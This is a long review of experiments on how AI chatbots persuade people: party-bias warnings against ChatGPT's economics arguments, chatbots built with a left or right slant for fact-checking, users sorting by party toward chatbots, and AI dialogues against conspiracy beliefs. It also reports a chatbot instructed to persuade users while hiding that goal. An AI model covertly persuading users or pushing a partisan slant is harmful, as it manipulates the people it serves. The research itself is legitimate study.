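In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) about a belief that most academic economists reject. The study covered six such beliefs, including that rent control improves affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen. Participants chose between each belief and its opposite, then rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 to 4. Of the people first surveyed, 93% at least moderately agreed with one or more of the six misconceptions. The researchers picked one of each person's misconceptions at random, and ChatGPT argued against it for three rounds, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible without inventing evidence.

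The researchers randomly assigned what people read beforehand. The control group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral, though companies try to reduce bias. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. The fourth group read a stronger version that also described Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The researchers used only true statements about Altman, so a campaigner could use him to make ChatGPT look hostile to either party without lying.

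| Before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 1.20 | |
| Lighter party warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong party warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The confidence interval for the 28% runs from 16% to 40%. In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning. The general notice made no detectable difference.

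The strong warning may have reduced ChatGPT's influence by somewhat more than 28%. The researchers selected people who had just expressed at least moderate agreement, and such people tend to give lower ratings when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. If this effect accounts for 0.2 points of the fall in each group, the conversation itself lowered agreement by 1.00 points in the control group and 0.66 after the strong warning. The warning would then have reduced ChatGPT's influence by 34%, which still leaves most of it in place.

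### Who the warning affected

In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them. The warnings increased this belief in both parties and largely closed the gap. They also reduced persuasion in both parties, with no significant difference between the parties.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested whether the warning's effect varied with people's self-reported knowledge of the topic, trust in AI, strength of party loyalty or affective polarisation (dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters). They found no clear differences.

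These null results do not rule out large differences. The strong warning's average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.056. The difference in its effect between two halves of the sample would have a standard error twice as large, about 0.11. If the warning had worked three times as well on one half as on the other (0.33 against 0.11), the experiment would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

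Everyone in the experiment held a view that most economists think is mistaken, so a high knowledge rating means someone felt informed but was, by that standard, wrong. An economist might react quite differently to the warning. The tests also concern only the warning, so they don't show whether knowledge of the topic or trust in AI changed how much the conversation itself persuaded people.

### Why warned people argued more

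The researchers considered three ways a warning might work. People might stop making an effort, dismiss what ChatGPT told them, or argue against it. To measure effort, the researchers counted the words each person wrote. To measure the other two, they had another language model read transcripts in pairs and pick the person who was more dismissive or, in a separate run, more argumentative. Each transcript went through about 30 comparisons, which the researchers converted into a score, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

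People who got the strong warning wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of disengaging or becoming more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best, because a threat to people's party should make them work to defend their view. The response also resembles the extra scrutiny that Edwards and Smith found people give to unwelcome arguments.

But someone with no wish to defend a party might do the same. Asking harder questions is sensible after learning that an advisor may be biased, and the scoring counted demands for justification as argumentative. People who remain unconvinced also have more to object to, so resistance could cause the arguing as well as result from it.

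*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) supports this doubt with an experiment that didn't mention parties. In it, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group got no information about the chatbot, another saw a prominent label saying its content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and hide that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the label and instructions. People who saw the instructions also reported more counterarguing, but were not clearly angrier. People who had been less favourable to the policy beforehand argued back more in general, but the instructions didn't affect them clearly differently. So people argue more when they know that someone is trying to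 persuade them, even when their party isn't involved.

One result from DiGiuseppe and Robison points the other way. By Bayes' rule, a Republican who has read that ChatGPT leans left should discount its argument that tax cuts don't pay for themselves, because a left-leaning source would make that argument anyway. If it argues against rent control, it is going against its supposed leaning, so the warning should if anything make the argument more believable. Yet the warning's effect persisted when the researchers accounted for whether the misconception fitted the person's party. People seem to have been reacting to the hostile party more than working out which arguments its bias would affect.

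I would not put much weight on this, because the way the researchers sorted beliefs by party is doubtful. They count worry about trade deficits and faith in "Buy American" as departures from the Republican position, although Trump has championed both. People may also have taken the warning to mean only that ChatGPT is unreliable about politics.

### Less trust without less influence

The strong party warning lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, less than half its effect on their economic beliefs. Other warnings have lowered trust much more but seem to have changed beliefs less.

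*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested inoculation, which means warning people about misleading information before they meet it and explaining how it misleads. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total, most participants read a one-sided article produced with ChatGPT that argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a passage explaining that AI picks up human biases and sometimes invents facts. Everyone then rated statements about trickle-down economics and their own trust in AI-generated information.

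The passage lowered trust in both experiments, by about 0.4 standard deviations. It did not significantly reduce the article's influence in either. In the second experiment, some participants instead read a short correction afterwards, which told them that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading and summarised criticisms of the theory. That did reduce the article's influence. The reported test statistics allow a rough estimate of how much of the influence each measure removed:

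| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the article | 11% | 30% |
| Correction after the article | not tested | 43% |
| Both | not tested | 76% |

The 30% loss is almost the same as the loss caused by the strong party warning. It is not statistically significant in the second experiment because each group had only about 100 people, compared with more than 500 in the economics experiment. The true loss could be anywhere from zero to roughly 60%, and the warning's effect did not differ significantly from the correction's. The two studies therefore conflict much less than their conclusions suggest.

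Spearing and colleagues think the warned readers may have known too little about trickle-down economics to find the flaws in the article. They chose the topic because people tend to have heard of it without knowing much detail. A reader who distrusts AI but can't say what is wrong with an argument may have nothing to replace it with, and the correction supplied a replacement. This would explain why the warning and the correction worked better together than either did alone. But the researchers did not test whether the warning worked better on people who knew more about the topic.

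A chatbot's nationality may also cause distrust. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, introduced the same model to 403 Americans either as "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or as "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. The model then argued against each person's view, either on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Before the conversation, people rated the supposedly Chinese model 0.26 standard deviations lower on "human-like trust", which covers good intentions and integrity, but the same on competence. Attitudes moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position, with no significant difference between the two labels.

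This experiment was also small, with less than a 40% chance of detecting a 28% loss of persuasion, which would have been about 3 points. The introduction described both models as state-of-the-art and never suggested that either was biased. A Chinese company also has no obvious interest in what Americans think about social media and stupidity. People high in collective narcissism, an inflated and defensive pride in one's nation, changed their minds less, but they resisted the "American" chatbot just as much as the "Chinese" one.

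The general warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* cut persuasion by almost half, but trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. Inoculation seemed to have the reverse pattern of effects.

| What people learned about the AI | Influence lost | Stated trust or liking |
|---|---|---|
| It is biased against your party | 28% | Trust in AI fell by 0.10 SD |
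| AI can be biased and invent facts | 11% and 30%, neither significant | Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 SD |
| AI may have instructions to persuade you | About 46% | No clear change in trust |
| This chatbot has instructions to persuade you and hide it | About half | Rated 5 points colder out of 100 |
| A Chinese company made it | None detected | Human-like trust was 0.26 SD lower |

(SD stands for standard deviation.) A fall in general trust is evidently a poor guide to how much influence a particular text will lose. The warnings that worked best attributed a motive to the AI, either to persuade the reader or to favour a hostile party. The experiments differ in too many other ways for the table to prove that the motive made the difference, but two comparisons within single experiments suggest that it did. In the economics experiment, the party warnings worked but the general notice that AI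 is imperfect had no effect, and in the British experiment, the instructions worked but the AI label had no effect.

People who trusted AI more were more persuaded by the search summaries described earlier, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* cites experiments, including one on conspiracy beliefs, in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by talking to it. Researchers measured trust in these cases but did not manipulate it, so the correlations don't establish that trust itself made people easier to persuade. If it did, a warning that lowers trust should reduce persuasion by a corresponding amount, but so far changes in trust and persuasion have not matched.

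### The idea that machines are neutral

People's trust in AI may come partly from their assumptions about machines in general. *Machine heuristic*, which develops a questionnaire to measure this kind of assumption, describes it as a mental shortcut that people apply to automated systems because they expect machines to perform better than humans. Someone using the shortcut might reason that a computer has no opinions or interests, so its answer must be objective. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who ask chatbots for advice on health and relationships, several respondents regarded chatbots as inherently unbiased. A warning about political bias contradicts this assumption.

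Labelling a text as AI-written should make it more credible if the machine heuristic is the main influence on readers, and less credible if dislike of AI is. An experiment in China found both effects. Its 433 participants used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the credibility of eight short science posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had written all eight, four true and four false, and each appeared at random with or without a red label marking it as AI-generated. The label lowered the ratings of true posts by 0.21 points and, according to the reported coefficients, raised those of false posts by about 0.7.

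The researchers suggest that the label made false claims seem more objective, while true posts lost the credit that readers give to a human expert who explains things well. A simpler explanation may be that the label made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had selected true posts that seemed credible in a pilot test and false ones that did not, so this uncertainty would have pushed both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale. The study used only eight posts, so the result may also depend on the particular texts.

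Participants also rated their attitude towards AI after reading the posts. The more negative their attitude, the more the label reduced the credibility of true posts on both topics. A more negative attitude also weakened the label's boost to the credibility of false posts, but only on food safety. Disliking AI therefore mostly made labelled posts less credible in general and did not help people tell true posts from false ones.

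Labels may matter more for posts like these than for conversations, because a reader of a post may not know who wrote it. In the British experiment, at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, including those who saw no label.

### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

People may also turn to AI because they distrust the alternative. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults health advice attributed to a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants rated its credibility from 1 to 5. In two of the three scenarios, some participants got advice that most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, while others got accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

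| | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| From the human nurse | 3.53 |
| From ChatGPT | 3.21 |
| From the "AI nurse" | 3.13 |
| Expected advice | 3.46 |
| Surprising advice | 3.12 |

Landrum and colleagues conclude that the content of the advice mattered more than its source, but this held only for whether the patient should follow the advice (0.28 points on a four-point scale for content, about 0.15 for source). The two effects on credibility were about the same size. Surprising advice lost about as much credibility whether it was attributed to a person or an AI, and it lost more when the stakes were high (0.48 points for chest pain, 0.20 for diet). All of the advice was accurate, so people's prior beliefs about health led them to rate accurate information lower.

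The researchers expected people to think the AI sources were less politically biased than the nurse, as the machine heuristic implies. In a scenario about freezing eggs to have children later, the source of the advice made no detectable difference to perceived bias. However, people typically rated every version of the advice as not politically biased, so there was little room for the AI sources to be rated less biased than the nurse.

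Participants also answered questions about medical scepticism, such as whether they understood their own health better than most doctors do. More sceptical participants rated the "AI nurse" as more competent (correlation .18), though scepticism accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings. Scepticism was unrelated to ratings of ChatGPT (−.04), and its weak negative correlation with ratings of the human nurse (−.08) could be due to chance. These results do not fit the idea that distrust of doctors simply pushes people towards AI, because more sceptical participants should then have rated ChatGPT as more competent too.

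People with more experience of AI tools gave higher ratings to all three sources, including the human nurse. This suggests that frequent users may just rate everything higher. Researchers who had asked only about ChatGPT would probably have reported that using AI makes people trust it.

### Knowing about AI and knowing about the topic

Someone who knows about AI may be aware that chatbots sometimes invent statistics, which is a reason for caution about all of a chatbot's answers. But they can't tell from this alone whether a particular figure about flu vaccines is invented. The nurse in the earlier example might recognise an invented figure at once, because knowledge of the topic helps people decide which answers to reject. In the trickle-down experiments, the warning gave readers some knowledge of AI, and the correction gave them some knowledge of the topic.

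Knowing about AI may not protect people much by itself. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased chatbots moved people's policy opinions and budget choices towards the bias, even against their own party's position. People who knew more about AI were only slightly less affected, and recognising the bias helped little.

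In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 participants in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot based on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Attitudes towards such food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. Among the 556 people who had seen it as risky, attitudes rose more in those who rated their knowledge of AI higher, and less in those who rated their experience with AI higher. Xi and colleagues suggest that understanding AI creates trust in it, while using it a lot exposes people to its mistakes.

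Their regression results suggest another explanation:

| For each extra point of self-rated | Attitude before the conversation | Extra change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | −0.52 | +0.17 |
| Experience with AI | +0.64 | −0.22 |

People with more AI knowledge had started out less favourable to genetically modified food, and people with more AI experience had started out more favourable. In both cases, the ratings that started lower rose further. This could be because they had more room to rise, or because unusually low ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. Every participant talked about genetically modified food, so no comparison group shows how much ratings rise without such a conversation. The self-ratings of knowledge and experience also probably overlap a good deal, since people who often use AI tend to think they understand it, and overlapping measures in the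 same regression can easily get opposite signs. The result for knowledge was only just significant (p = .042).

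## Fact-checks by left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots

The economics experiment warned people that ChatGPT was biased but didn't change its instructions. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built one chatbot that leaned left and another that leaned right, and had 705 Americans check political headlines with them. Participants' politics had little effect on whether they accepted a chatbot's verdict, but a large effect on which chatbot they picked.

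### How the chatbots got their leanings

Both chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-5.1, with live web search. The researchers limited each one's searches to news sites that AllSides, which rates outlets' political leanings, puts on the left or on the right. They also instructed each chatbot to reflect a left-wing or right-wing outlook clearly enough for readers to notice. Every answer had to open with a verdict (true, false or unverifiable) and cite at least three articles from the permitted sites. It also had to cite a professional fact-checker, such as Snopes, where possible. This requirement probably kept both chatbots fairly accurate. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one did slightly worse, mostly on true headlines.

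The researchers listed some of each chatbot's sources, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but never told participants which way either chatbot leaned.

The headlines were at most six months old, and half were false. A separate group of 356 people rated how good each headline would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true, from 1 to 5. A headline counted as left-leaning if raters thought it would help Democrats and right-leaning if they thought it would help Republicans, regardless of who published it. The researchers dropped headlines with a nearly neutral average rating and drew 33 from each combination of true or false and left- or right-leaning.

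In Study 1, 412 people rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5. They then checked four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, asking as many questions as they liked, and rated each headline again. In Study 2, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. People rated their trust in the headlines, not in the chatbots, so a change in rating is a form of belief change.

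### Measuring political distance

At the end, participants placed themselves and the chatbots they had used on 7-point political scales. He and colleagues computed two distances from these answers:

distance from the chatbot = |reader's leaning − leaning the reader sees in the chatbot|

distance from the headline = |reader's leaning − headline's leaning|

Suppose 7 is the most liberal point on every scale. A conservative who places himself at 2 and the chatbot at 5 is 3 points from the chatbot. He checks a headline that scored 4 out of 5 for helping Democrats. Converted to a 7-point scale, that score becomes 1 + 1.5 × (4 − 1) = 5.5, so he is 3.5 points from the headline. A moderate at 4 can be at most 3 points from any chatbot or headline, so only people with fairly strong views can have the largest distances.

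People rated the chatbots' leanings after using them, so someone annoyed by a verdict may have decided that the chatbot leaned the other way. To check this, the researchers could use the leaning they had built into each chatbot, which participants could not influence. True headlines gained negligibly more trust when that leaning matched the reader's than when it didn't. In random pairs of rating changes, one from each group, the change would be larger with the like-minded chatbot only 11 percentage points more often than it would be smaller.

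### Right and wrong verdicts

| Average change in trust (5-point scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Wrong verdicts on true headlines misled participants about as much as right verdicts helped them. On false headlines, wrong verdicts moved participants only about a half or a third as far as right ones. Participants already trusted the false headlines less, so some may have known enough to resist the wrong verdicts. This comparison between right and wrong verdicts is rough because the chatbots' errors were not random. A headline that misled a chatbot with web search was probably unusual in other ways.

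Even a verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust. After this verdict, trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points in Study 1, although it rose by 0.19 points in Study 2.

If every chatbot's verdicts had the effects found in Study 1, the gains and losses on true headlines would cancel out at an accuracy of about 51% (0.96 / (0.93 + 0.96)). A chatbot's value as a fact-checker therefore depends heavily on how often it is right. This may be why *Artificial intelligence is ineffective and potentially harmful for fact checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's fact-checks did not generally help people tell true headlines from false ones. According to He and colleagues, ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines in that experiment as true. It also had no web search, and participants saw screenshots instead of talking to it.

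### True headlines that the reader would rather not believe

The exception to the general pattern came in Study 1, among true headlines that were politically distant from the reader. The interaction between the two distances was −0.051 (p < .01), and the coefficient for distance from the chatbot was 0.099. If the researchers entered the distances as they stood, as their equation suggests, then for true headlines:

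effect of one more point of distance from the chatbot = 0.099 − 0.051 × distance from the headline

The chatbot's distance makes no difference for a headline 2 points away, but for a headline 4 points away, each point of distance from the chatbot lowers the gain in trust by about 0.11. A reader who sees the chatbot as 4 points away would gain 0.42 points less than one who sees it as sharing their views. That is almost half the average effect of a correct verdict, so the interaction matters more for strong partisans than one would expect from the −0.051 estimate, provided that the relationship stays linear at these distances.

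The researchers also split readers into thirds by how politically distant the chatbot seemed to them. The most distant chatbots raised trust in true but politically distant headlines clearly less than those in the middle third did. Chatbots that readers saw as close to themselves did not differ significantly from either group. The evidence therefore favours a chatbot that seems moderate over one that seems opposed to the reader's views, but it does not favour a like-minded chatbot over a moderate one.

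Motivated reasoning could explain this, since a reader who dislikes both the headline and the source has a reason to resist the fact-check and an excuse for doing so. Readers may also be sensibly discounting a biased source. But in either case, a conservative should also discount a left-leaning chatbot that calls good news for Republicans false. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines, so neither explanation fits all the results.

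Study 2 did not show the interaction. Most participants had chosen a chatbot with views close to their own, so few used one with views far from theirs.

Study 2 produced a different result about attitudes, but it is hard to interpret. He and colleagues write that trust fell less for congruent false headlines, which would mean that people held on to falsehoods that suited their side. But they report a coefficient of +0.157 for distance from the headline, which by their own definitions means that trust fell less as the headline became more distant. Either the sign or the sentence seems to be wrong. If the sign is right, trust in distant headlines may have fallen less because it started closer to the bottom of the scale. Study 1 found no effect of this kind, so the result is weak evidence for either reading.

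Other experiments also suggest that party makes only a modest difference to how people respond to an AI's fact-check. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, tested whether the effect of each of two kinds of AI help on people's accuracy depended on their party. One difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the two tests. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann and colleagues (2025) found that AI fact-checks can do more than traditional ones to stop Republicans from sharing false posts by other Republicans. They suggest that the machine heuristic may make an AI's verdict seem less partisan.

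### Choosing a chatbot

When people in Study 2 could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Moderates also favored the left-leaning chatbot (75.4%), perhaps because they thought better of its outlets, so the higher figure for liberals doesn't show that they had a stronger preference for a like-minded source. Compared with moderates, liberals were 13 percentage points more likely to choose the left-leaning chatbot, while conservatives were 40 points more likely to choose the right-leaning one. Participants had to choose between two lists of news outlets with no neutral option, so their choices may reflect attitudes to those outlets more than attitudes to chatbots.

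Choice gives prior attitudes a way to affect beliefs even if everyone responds identically to a given verdict. Imagine a true headline that the left-leaning chatbot calls true and the right-leaning one calls false. Everyone gains 0.93 points of trust after "true" and loses 0.96 after "false", as in Study 1, and people choose chatbots as they did in Study 2, where 35.8% of conservatives picked the left-leaning one. Liberals would then gain 0.72 points on average and conservatives would lose 0.28. The gap between them is the difference in their choices multiplied by the difference between the two verdicts' effects:

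gap = (0.888 − 0.358) × (0.93 + 0.96) = 1.0

This gap would be zero if the researchers had assigned the chatbots at random. An experiment with random assignment, such as Study 1, can therefore find that attitudes hardly matter, even though the same people would end up one point apart if they chose their own sources.

The gap also depends on the chatbots disagreeing. He and colleagues' two chatbots usually gave the same, correct verdict, so the choice between them could rarely do harm. It may have done some in Study 2, where liberals and conservatives began with about equal trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After a chatbot correctly called these headlines true, conservatives trusted them less than liberals did. The researchers report no such gap in Study 1, but the difference between the studies may be due to chance.

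### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

Users of the social network X can reply to a post to ask a chatbot whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025, made to either Grok, X's own chatbot, or its rival Perplexity. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. The politics of X's users cannot alone explain this difference, because both chatbots were available there.

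The two chatbots gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both rated. If real readers divided between the chatbots as sharply as the participants in Study 2 and responded as strongly, disagreement at that rate would push liberals and conservatives apart by at most 0.14 points per post on average. The gap would be smaller if some disagreements favoured one side and some the other.

Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier research. When participants knew which chatbot had written a fact-check, their responses split by party for Grok but not for Perplexity. The chatbots tested by He and colleagues had no famous name or owner, which may be why their leanings mattered so little. Attitudes towards a particular AI brand can apparently divide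 people's responses in a way that a list of news sources does not.

Requests on X are an imperfect sign of which chatbots people trust. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, and an AI model classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users call on Grok mainly to mock a post's author.

Grok judged 51.4% of the questioned posts to be true, counting only posts it judged true or false. So readers questioned true posts about as often as false ones, and in Study 1 political distance weakened the fact-checks when the information was true. Grok also gave readers less to check than He and colleagues' chatbots did. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches.

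### Reputation and actual leaning

People who choose a chatbot for its politics may not get the politics they expect. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes research in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political issues. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were slanted. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the researchers behind a similar assessment of models released by late summer 2025, reports that people judged Grok's answers the most left-wing. Republicans who preferred Grok that year were probably responding more to its reputation, or that of its owner, Elon Musk, than to its answers.

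Grok may have moved closer to its reputation since then. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an October 2026 test in which the research group Convovo pressed two models to recommend candidates in 479 American elections. When they named a major-party candidate, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican about 92% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat about 97% of the time. Convovo accessed the models through the developer interface, and the ordinary Grok and ChatGPT apps refused to answer the same question. Recommending a candidate is also a different task from judging a factual claim, so these results don't show that the two models' fact-checks are as far apart.

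Party differences in attitudes to AI companies are also growing. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, which conflicts with the idea that ChatGPT is a Democratic product.

### How far sorting could go

Most Americans have not divided along political lines in which chatbots they use. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 44% of adults said they used ChatGPT and only 8% said they used Grok.

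When people can choose freely among chatbots, they sort by party to some extent, even when they are paid for accuracy. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and later picked one to use in a task that paid for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Anthropic's Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one. In all, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. The reported figures imply that about 77% did so when they could see brand names and 65% when they saw only neutral labels, so habit and the answers themselves probably matter as well as the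 name.

Sorting might also make the chatbots disagree more, because developers use people's ratings to adjust their models. To test this, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical small models on simulated feedback, 90% from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. The copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model. In a simulation with 5,000 users, small initial differences between models could grow as each model attracted a like-minded audience and learned from it.

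A split of 90 to 10 is much more extreme than the sorting in the companion experiment, and the researchers intended it as a stress test. The effect also depends on each company learning mainly from its own users. In a trial with one small model, replacing separate feedback with feedback from the whole population cut the share of differing answers from 31.9% to 3.8%. Rival companies have little reason to share such data, so if their users divide by party, pooling feedback within each company would not be enough to keep the models' answers similar.

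## Conspiracy believers in conversation with an AI

In the fact-checking experiments, people judged headlines that the researchers had picked. Someone who has believed for years that the moon landings were a hoax should be harder to persuade. Psychologists have often assumed that believers dismiss contrary facts because conspiracy theories meet a need, such as a need for control or for feeling unique. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested another explanation, that believers had not been given good enough evidence. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, so a general rebuttal may miss whatever convinced a particular person. A language model can respond to that person's own reasons.

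### Talking people out of a theory they had named

Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, in their own words, and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned those who had rated it above the midpoint to one of two conversations with the model. In one, the model received their reasons, along with instructions to talk them out of the theory. In the other, it discussed an unrelated topic. After three rounds, or about eight minutes, participants rated the sentence again.

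In the smaller of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory with an AI than among those who did not (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the larger one, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). Belief fell by about a fifth in both. In the smaller experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the others. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant return towards the original belief. Even if the 14% who did not complete the follow-up had all returned to their first rating, the difference would still be 12.7 points.

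These figures come from the original article, which has since needed correcting. In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers, in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues published corrected data that September, which still show belief falling by about 20%. A reanalysis by the same three researchers in *Just the Facts* puts the two effects at 17.0 and 12.8 points. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

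### Why the control group talked about something else

As in the economics experiment with ChatGPT, people who qualify by giving a high rating tend to give a lower one next time, even if their belief hasn't changed. Suppose someone is equally likely to answer 40, 50 or 60 on any occasion. If the experiment admits only people who answer at least 50, the midpoint, this person gets in after answering 50 or 60, which average 55. Their next answer will average 50, so their belief will seem to have fallen by 5 points on average.

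This drift is called regression to the mean. A control group that met the same entry requirement drifts too, so subtracting its change from the treated group's change leaves the effect of the conversation. The economics experiment had no such control group.

In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, average belief fell only slightly, from 80.6 to 79.2, among conspiracy believers who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic (firefighters, American healthcare, or cats and dogs). Most had started far above the cut-off of 50, so few had qualified because of one unusually high answer. They also rated the same statement again soon after the first time and may have remembered their first rating.

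### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 experiments did not show why the conversations worked. People may have deferred to a machine they thought neutral, warmed to a patient listener, or given in to long replies. The measurement could also be at fault, because the rated sentence often included the person's own evidence. A lower rating might mean only that they had given up that evidence.

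Study 1 of *Just the Facts* tested these explanations with 1,290 believers. It compared the original conversation with seven versions that each changed one feature. If a feature is necessary, belief should fall less without it.

| Version | Average fall in belief (95% interval) | Went from above 50 to below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | 16.5% |
| People told that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | 14.8% |
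| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | 15.0% |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | 17.5% |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | 19.5% |
| Belief rated before people elaborated on their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | 20.3% |
| Rated sentence left out people's own evidence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | 19.0% |
| AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | 5.7% |

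Only the version without evidence clearly differed from the original, by 7.2 points (2.8 to 11.4). Study 1 had no control group, so the drop in belief measured for each version probably includes a point or so of drift. This hardly affects comparisons between versions, but it matters for estimating the effect that remained without evidence. If the drift was 1.4 points, as in Study 2, the AI without evidence lowered belief by about 2.4 points and the original by about 9.5.

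The other comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the original effect. Telling people about the AI's aim, for example, could have reduced the fall in belief by up to 6.1 points or increased it by up to 2.5. That range includes a 28% loss of persuasion, the same as the strong party warning caused in the economics experiment, and even a loss of half. Disclosure evidently did not eliminate the effect, but it may have weakened it considerably.

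Study 2, with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. One group had the full conversation, another read a single message responding to their reasons, and the control group had unrelated conversations.

| Study 2 | Average fall in belief | Went from above 50 to below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Single message | 11.8 | 16.8% |
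| Unrelated conversation | 1.4 | 1.5% |

Measured against the control group, the single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect (58% to 101%). In the experiments with students, a one-line hint persuaded far fewer people than a conversation did. Like the hint, the single message was one-way, but it contained reasons, so reasons may explain much of the conversation's advantage over the hint.

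### Facts or reasoning

The evidence in *Just the Facts* concerns facts and reasoning together, although the title mentions only facts. In the version that failed, the researchers had forbidden the AI to use counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason. It still said that the theory was false, but then turned to stories, analogies and feelings. In 91% of these conversations, its first message appealed to empathy, for instance by asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The comparison therefore shows that evidence and reasoning, taken together, are needed for a large effect, but not how much each contributes.

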